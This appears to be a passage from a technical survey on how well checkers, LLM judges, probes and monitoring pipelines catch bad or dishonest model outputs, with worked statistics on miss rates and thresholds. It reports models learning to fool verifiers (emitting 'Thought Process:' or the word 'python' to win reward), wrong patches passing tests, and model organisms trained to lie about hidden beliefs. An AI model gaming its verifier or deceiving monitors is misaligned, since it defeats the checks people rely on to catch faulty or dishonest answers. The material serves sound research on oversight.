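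Rule-based checkers mostly fail by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form. A simple checker may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. Xin found that four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically equivalent to the key. A checker's settings alone can therefore make an accurate model look inaccurate.

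Test suites usually make the opposite error, accepting wrong patches because they check too few cases. Rajan searched for patches that were known to be wrong but would still pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a version of the bug collection that Khullar and colleagues used, and found them for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. Because the search was deliberate, this figure doesn't measure how often an ordinary wrong patch passes, but training a coding agent to pass the tests creates similar pressure to find such patches. Adding tests written by a language model did not reliably help, because 61.9% of them were defective and rejected the correct patch.

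Judges based on language models can be easy to fool. Zhao and colleagues submitted replies that contained only a symbol, such as a colon, or a stock opening phrase, such as "Thought Process:". On average, Llama 3 70B accepted 80.6% of these empty replies, GPT-4o accepted 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 accepted 6.0%. When they trained a model against a judge with this weakness, 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". A model can therefore still learn to fool an external verifier if the verifier's verdict is used as the reward.

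Gupta and Joshi conclude that in training, a verifier's error rate matters less than whether the model can learn to trigger those errors. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% accuracy, compared with 76% under correct rewards. Egashira and colleagues used a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to write the word, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when trained with a correct checker.

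A verifier's miss rate can also rise as the model it checks improves. Zhou and colleagues tested a verifier on answers from progressively stronger models, without giving it reference answers. It missed 32% of the weakest model's wrong answers and 83% of the strongest model's, probably because stronger models' mistakes are less obvious. A developer who upgrades the help page's model therefore needs to test the verifier again, even if the verifier hasn't changed.

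### Errors that different models share

Adding a verifier reduces misses only if it catches bad outputs that the others miss. If two verifiers each miss 30% of bad outputs and their misses are independent, only 9% get past both. If they miss the same outputs, the figure stays at 30%.

A verifier that is a different model is only partly independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, which supports choosing a verifier from another family. But it was also higher between more accurate models, so a developer who picks the best model from each of several companies may find that they share more errors than expected.

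This is compatible with the success of Tan and colleagues' cross-model probe, which used a second model that rarely repeated the first one's fixed errors, because two models can differ on most of their mistakes and still share far more than chance would produce. Shared mistakes are the most dangerous because the second model's agreement makes them look confirmed.

Adding more judges soon stops helping. According to Gupta and Joshi, Kohli found that a panel of nine leading models carried only about as much information as two independent votes. With $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation $\rho$, a standard formula for the effective number of votes is

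$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Nine judges are equivalent to two independent judges when the correlation between them, $\rho$, is about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.3 independent ones. More sophisticated ways of combining the nine verdicts closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

Changing the type of judge may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with decision models, a separate kind of automated judge, on grading work against written criteria. The two types of judge made correlated errors, even when the researchers switched to the vendors' more capable models. The language models also made nearly all of the errors that one decision model made confidently. The judges may not have misunderstood the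 work in all of these cases, because the human graders sometimes disagreed and followed conventions that the criteria did not state. The researchers could not separate these causes with their data.

### The same denial, true and false

External verifiers are most useful for checking facts about the world, such as whether the heater was recalled. They have no outside record to consult when the question is what the model itself believes or wants.

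Cooney and colleagues designed their organisms so that the final replies alone would not reveal a lie. When the organism that secretly assumes the user is a woman denies knowing the user's gender, it is lying, but an ordinary Qwen model can truthfully give the same answer. The organism also truthfully denies knowing the user's age or hair colour, so a detector cannot succeed by flagging every denial. A more capable outside judge cannot distinguish the lie from the ordinary model's truthful answer by reading more carefully, because the two replies can be identical.

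An outsider who can run the model has more ways to catch a lie. For the *Liars' Bench* questions whose correct answers might help someone do harm, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts an answer as a lie if it differs from the one the model gives under neutral conditions. This comparison does not work on a model that has learned to deny its secret in every conversation. An auditor can still expose the secret with a task that depends on it without mentioning it, such as the French translation that revealed the assumed gender. To choose such a task, though, the auditor must already suspect what the secret is.

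Activations and token probabilities can differ even when the words do not. Probes read them without relying on the model to describe itself, so the weak self-predictions that Blandfort and Pawar found do not count against probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe could separate identically worded denials, though it did worse on some model organisms. The advantage may be smaller for behaviour that nobody has deliberately trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues gave an outside agent three tools for reading activations, and none helped it predict how naturally occurring behaviour would change. But when the denial never varies and the auditor does not know what to look for, a lie and a true denial can differ only in the model's internal state.

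## How many bad outputs get through a deployed pipeline?

A check that catches 73.2% of dishonest outputs lets more than a quarter of them through. If dishonest outputs are rare, most of the check's flags are false alarms. A second check by the same model may help much less than you would expect from its miss rate alone.

### From rates to counts

Suppose the appliance maker's help page gives 10,000 answers, 200 of them dishonest. The company uses a probe that catches 73.2% of dishonest answers and flags 1% of honest ones, the rates Cooney and colleagues obtained after correcting an earlier result. The probe catches about 146 dishonest answers and misses about 54. It also flags about 98 of the 9,800 honest answers, so roughly 60% of the answers it flags are dishonest.

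If only 20 of the 10,000 answers are dishonest, the same probe catches 15, misses 5 and raises 100 false alarms, so 13% of its flags are correct.

| Dishonest answers in 10,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are right | Passed answers that are dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,464 | 536 | 80 | 95% | 6.3% |
| 200 | 146 | 54 | 98 | 60% | 0.55% |
| 20 | 15 | 5 | 100 | 13% | 0.05% |

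These counts are illustrative, not estimates for a real product, because nobody knows how often deployed models lie and the probe's rates come from a single role-playing test. The best recent probe caught a median of 40% of the lies told by models trained to hide a goal, with a false alarm rate of about 2%. At those rates, 120 of the 200 dishonest answers would get through, and 29% of the flagged answers would be dishonest.

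Write $\pi$ for the share of outputs that are bad, $m$ for the miss rate and $f$ for the false-alarm rate. The odds that a flagged output is bad are

$$\frac{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{flag})}{P(\text{good}\mid\text{flag})}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{1-m}{f}$$

A flag from this probe multiplies the odds that an answer is dishonest by 73.2. Odds of 1 to 49 become about 3 to 2, but odds of 1 to 499 become only about 1 to 7. When bad outputs are rare, reducing false alarms improves the accuracy of the flags more than catching more lies does. With 20 dishonest answers, even if the probe caught all of them, only 17% of its flags would be correct.

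The last column of the table can make a check look better than it is, because if 20 of 10,000 answers are dishonest, 99.8% are honest without any check.

### What a second check adds

Suppose two checks each miss 20% of bad outputs, and the pipeline withholds anything that either one flags. A bad output then gets through only if both checks miss it. If their misses are independent, that happens to 4% of bad outputs, or 8 of the 200. If the misses have a correlation of $\rho$, the joint miss rate is

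$$P(\text{both miss})=m^2+\rho\,m(1-m)$$

The $m^2$ term is the joint miss rate for independent checks. The remaining term, $\rho m(1-m)$, is the covariance of the two misses, since each miss is a yes-or-no event with variance $m(1-m)$. With $\rho=0.5$, both checks miss 12% of bad outputs, or 24 of the 200. The added check would miss 20% of all bad outputs, but it misses 60% of those that reach it because the first check has already removed most of the easy ones.

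A second self-check by the same model will probably correlate highly with the first, because both depend on the model's false beliefs, such as the outdated load figure. If the correlation is 1, the second check catches nothing that the first missed.

Using different models lowers the correlation but does not remove it. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Even when all nine gave the same answer, they were right only 91% of the time. If two checks on the help page each missed 20%, and their misses were as correlated as these errors, between 7% and 14% would get past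 both.

Combining different signals from one model may not help much either. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026), combining scores such as token probabilities and sample agreement raised the AUROC by an average of only 0.004 over the best single score.

The gain should be larger when the checks catch different faults. Suppose half the bad answers are lies and half are sincere mistakes. A check for uncertainty catches 90% of the mistakes and 10% of the lies, while a confession catches 10% of the mistakes and 90% of the lies. Each misses half of all bad answers, but together they miss only 9% if their misses are independent within each type of fault. Two checks with the same miss rates would together miss 25% if their misses were independent across all bad answers. This pair does better because its misses are negatively correlated overall.

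A developer with a set of labelled bad outputs can run both checks on them and count how many pass both, without estimating a correlation. The developer also needs to count false alarms. If two independent checks each flag 1% of honest answers, together they would flag about 195 of the 9,800, compared with 98 for one check.

### Choosing a threshold from the costs

If a check gives a reliable probability $p$ that an answer is bad, showing the answer has an expected cost of $p\,c_{\text{miss}}$, and withholding it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{\text{alarm}}$. The company should withhold the answer when

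$$p>\frac{c_{\text{alarm}}}{c_{\text{alarm}}+c_{\text{miss}}}$$

This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who studied when a classifier should decline to decide. If a false alarm costs €2 and a miss costs €100, the company should withhold any answer with more than a 2% chance of being bad. If a miss costs only €20, the threshold is 9%. *Removable Defects* (2026) concludes that the threshold is an economic choice, so developers should be able to change it when the stakes change.

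Most self-checks don't give reliable probabilities, so a developer can try several thresholds on labelled data and add up the harm from errors at each one. The table does this for a hypothetical check with an AUROC of 0.90, used on 10,000 answers of which 200 are bad. The check's scores for good and bad answers are assumed to follow bell curves of equal width.

| Good answers flagged | Bad answers missed | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs €20 | Total cost if a miss costs €100 |
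|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no check) | 200 | 0 | €4,000 | €20,000 |
| 1% | 139 | 98 | €2,976 | €14,096 |
| 5% | 87 | 490 | €2,720 | €9,680 |
| 10% | 60 | 980 | €3,160 | €7,960 |
| 20% | 33 | 1,960 | €4,580 | €7,220 |
| 30% | 20 | 2,940 | €6,280 | €7,880 |

When a miss costs €100, the 1% false-alarm rate that researchers often use costs almost twice as much as the best threshold shown. When a miss costs €20, flagging 20% of good answers costs more than having no check.

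The best threshold also depends on how common bad answers are. If only 20 of the 10,000 are bad and a miss costs €100, the best threshold would flag about 1.5% of good answers and miss 13 of the 20 bad ones. That may be cheapest on average, but it would be a poor choice if one of the 13 could start a fire, so the company might set a separate cost for misses on safety questions.

These harms are often hard to estimate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that the right penalty for an error depends on the problem, the application and the users. Besides wasting staff time, a false alarm can prompt the model to revise sound work, as Theron found.

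### Abstaining, asking a person and escalating

The harm from a miss or a false alarm depends on what the pipeline does with flagged answers. The next table shows what happens to the 244 answers that the probe flags when 200 of the 10,000 are dishonest. It assumes that staff judge flagged answers correctly 90% of the time, and that an external verifier misses 20% of the dishonest ones and rejects 5% of the honest ones.

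| Response to a flag | Dishonest answers shown | Honest answers withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the answer | 54 | 98 |
| Have staff decide | 68 | 10 |
| Have an external verifier decide | 83 | 5 |

Reviewing the flagged answers releases most of the honest ones, but also some dishonest ones that the probe had caught. None of the three responses affects the 54 that the probe never flagged. To catch more of those, the company has to lower the probe's threshold. A review step makes that more practical because customers can still receive answers that were flagged by mistake.

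Abstaining is the simplest response, and a model can do it without a separate check. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes telling a model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong one. The expected score for an answer with probability $p$ of being right is

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p>t$. A target of 90% therefore corresponds to a penalty of 9 points. In an earlier attempt to train models on such targets, error rates barely responded to the target in the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) attributes this to the training algorithm and the reward design, and reports training a single model that does adjust to different targets. Such a model still answers when it is wrongly confident, and the method gives it no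 reason to withhold a lie.

Asking a person adds the cost of the review and the risk that the reviewer is wrong. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) gives a rule that includes both. For an answer the pipeline would otherwise show, with review cost $c_{\text{rev}}$ and reviewer accuracy $a$, the company should ask a person when

$$p\,c_{\text{miss}}>c_{\text{rev}}+(1-a)\left[p\,c_{\text{miss}}+(1-p)\,c_{\text{alarm}}\right]$$

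Suppose missing a bad answer costs €100, a review costs €2 and wrongly withholding a good answer costs €10. If $p$ is the probability that an answer is bad, a perfect reviewer is worth using when $p$ exceeds 2%, and a reviewer who is right 90% of the time is worth using when $p$ exceeds 3.3%. If staff can review only a fixed number of answers, they should start with those where a review is expected to save the most.

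Escalating to an external verifier works best when the verifier has evidence the model lacks, such as the recall register. Passing uncertain cases to another language model may help little. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports that doing so produced only small gains because the judges made many of the same errors.

### What a guarantee covers

Some methods, sometimes called conformal risk control, can guarantee a limit on the error rate among the answers a pipeline releases. The developer labels a sample of outputs, called a calibration set, and uses it to choose the release threshold. For each candidate threshold, the developer computes an upper bound, the highest error rate among released answers that is plausible given the sample. Starting from the strictest threshold, the developer relaxes it as long as this bound stays below the target $\alpha$. The error rate among released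 answers is then at most $\alpha$, except for a small chance $\delta$ that the calibration set was misleading.

The safety margin in the bound matters. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) had language models choose the better of two summaries, with a target of at least 90% agreement with people. It repeated the test on 1,000 random splits of the data, each with 500 calibration examples. A threshold for GPT-4 that just met the target on those examples met it on new examples in only 47.5% of the runs. With the margin, and with weaker models passing uncertain cases up to GPT-4, the system met the target in 90.8% of the runs. It judged almost the same share of cases, 55.7% compared with 57.7% for GPT-4 alone.

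A guarantee can require withholding many answers. If a share $\mu$ of all answers is wrong, even a perfect check must withhold at least

$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

of them to reach the target. With 40% of answers wrong and a target of 10%, that is a third of all answers. Kotte applied this formula to small open-weight models that got 80% of a set of search questions wrong, and the minimum was 78%. In 716 combinations of model, task, score and target, all with targets of at most 20%, the most successful method could certify only 80. None of the 80 exceeded its target on test data from the same source.

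The guarantee limits the error rate among released answers, not the miss rate. The probe in the opening example misses 27% of the lies, but it would still satisfy a guarantee that at most 1% of released answers are dishonest. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Certify or Refuse* that a pipeline can also satisfy such a guarantee by releasing almost nothing. Their method therefore certifies a system only if it meets the error limit and also answers a minimum share of questions.

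All of this assumes that the calibration examples and the future cases are independent draws from the same distribution. A new product, a new kind of customer or a new version of the model can break that assumption. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, such as from one set of trivia questions to the search questions, and the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 tests. Adjusting the threshold during use, based on errors in the released answers, did no better. A monitor that also received the correct labels for withheld answers stayed within the target in all 16 tests, but few companies have those labels.

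A change in the mix of questions can raise the overall error rate even if the model gets no worse at any type of question. Suppose the error rate is 1% on ordinary questions and 31% on questions about electrical loads. If load questions make up 10% of the total, the overall error rate is 4%. If a cold winter doubles their share, it rises to 7%. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem and Pontes, 2026) found that under mild changes of this sort, a standard method exceeded its error limit in up to 47% of trials. The paper proposes setting limits for each group as well as overall.

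### Measuring a self-check's miss rate

The test should use outputs the deployed model has just produced, because stored examples can hide self-attribution bias, as Khullar and colleagues showed. The labels should come from outside the model, for example from records, test suites or people. If the model labels its own outputs, it will mark the old load figure as correct, and the miss won't be counted. Wrong labels can also make a good check look bad. If 10 of 100 supposed lies are honest answers, a perfect lie detector appears to miss 10%.

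If another model supplies the labels, people should check a sample. Theron compared an automated judge with a human reading of 30 flawed solutions, and the two agreed on where the first error was in 28 of them. That is 93% agreement, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 79% to 98%.

The developer should set the threshold on separate data before looking at the test results. Otherwise, the threshold will partly fit chance features of the test set, and the miss rate will look too low. Estimating the false-alarm rate also requires a large sample. Ten false alarms in 1,000 good outputs is a rate of 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 1.8%. In the example with 20 dishonest answers, 23% of flags would be right at the low end of that interval and 7% at the high end.

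Results for sincere mistakes, lies about facts and lies about hidden goals belong in separate rows, because a check can have a low overall miss rate and still miss most lies. If lies are a tenth of the bad cases, a check that misses 5% of mistakes and 80% of lies has an overall miss rate of 12.5%. Gupta and Joshi recommend similar reporting for verifiers used in training. They recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, and reporting them with intervals for each category.

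Finding enough bad cases is usually the hardest part. Labelling only the flagged outputs shows how many flags are right but doesn't reveal misses, so the developer also has to label a random sample of outputs that passed. In the example with 200 dishonest answers, 54 of the roughly 9,756 passed answers are dishonest, and a random sample of 500 would contain about three of them. Provoking the model into bad behaviour produces more cases, but these may be easier or harder for the check to catch than faults in ordinary use.

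### Zero misses in 50 cases

Suppose the developer collects 50 bad outputs and the check catches all of them. If the true miss rate is $m$ and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is $(1-m)^{50}$. The highest miss rate that would still produce it at least 5% of the time is

$$m_{\text{max}}=1-0.05^{1/50}\approx 5.8\%$$

The 5.8% figure is a one-sided 95% upper limit. A two-sided 95% interval runs from 0% to 7.1%. A check that missed 10% of dishonest answers would catch 50 in a row only about once in 200 tests, so the result is good evidence against a miss rate that high. But it doesn't show that the check catches everything. At a miss rate of 5.8%, about 12 of the 200 dishonest answers in the opening example would still get through.

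The developer would need 299 bad cases without a miss to bring the upper limit on the miss rate below 1%, and 2,995 to bring it below 0.1%. Finding 299 by random sampling means labelling about 15,000 outputs if 2% of outputs are bad, and about 150,000 if 0.2% are. *Removable Defects* describes the same problem for rare disasters, where the number of labelled examples needed grows in proportion to the damage a single miss can do.

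The 5.8% upper limit also depends on the 50 cases being independent. If they are ten samples from each of five prompts, and the check always succeeds or always fails on a given prompt, there are effectively only five observations, and the upper limit is 45%.
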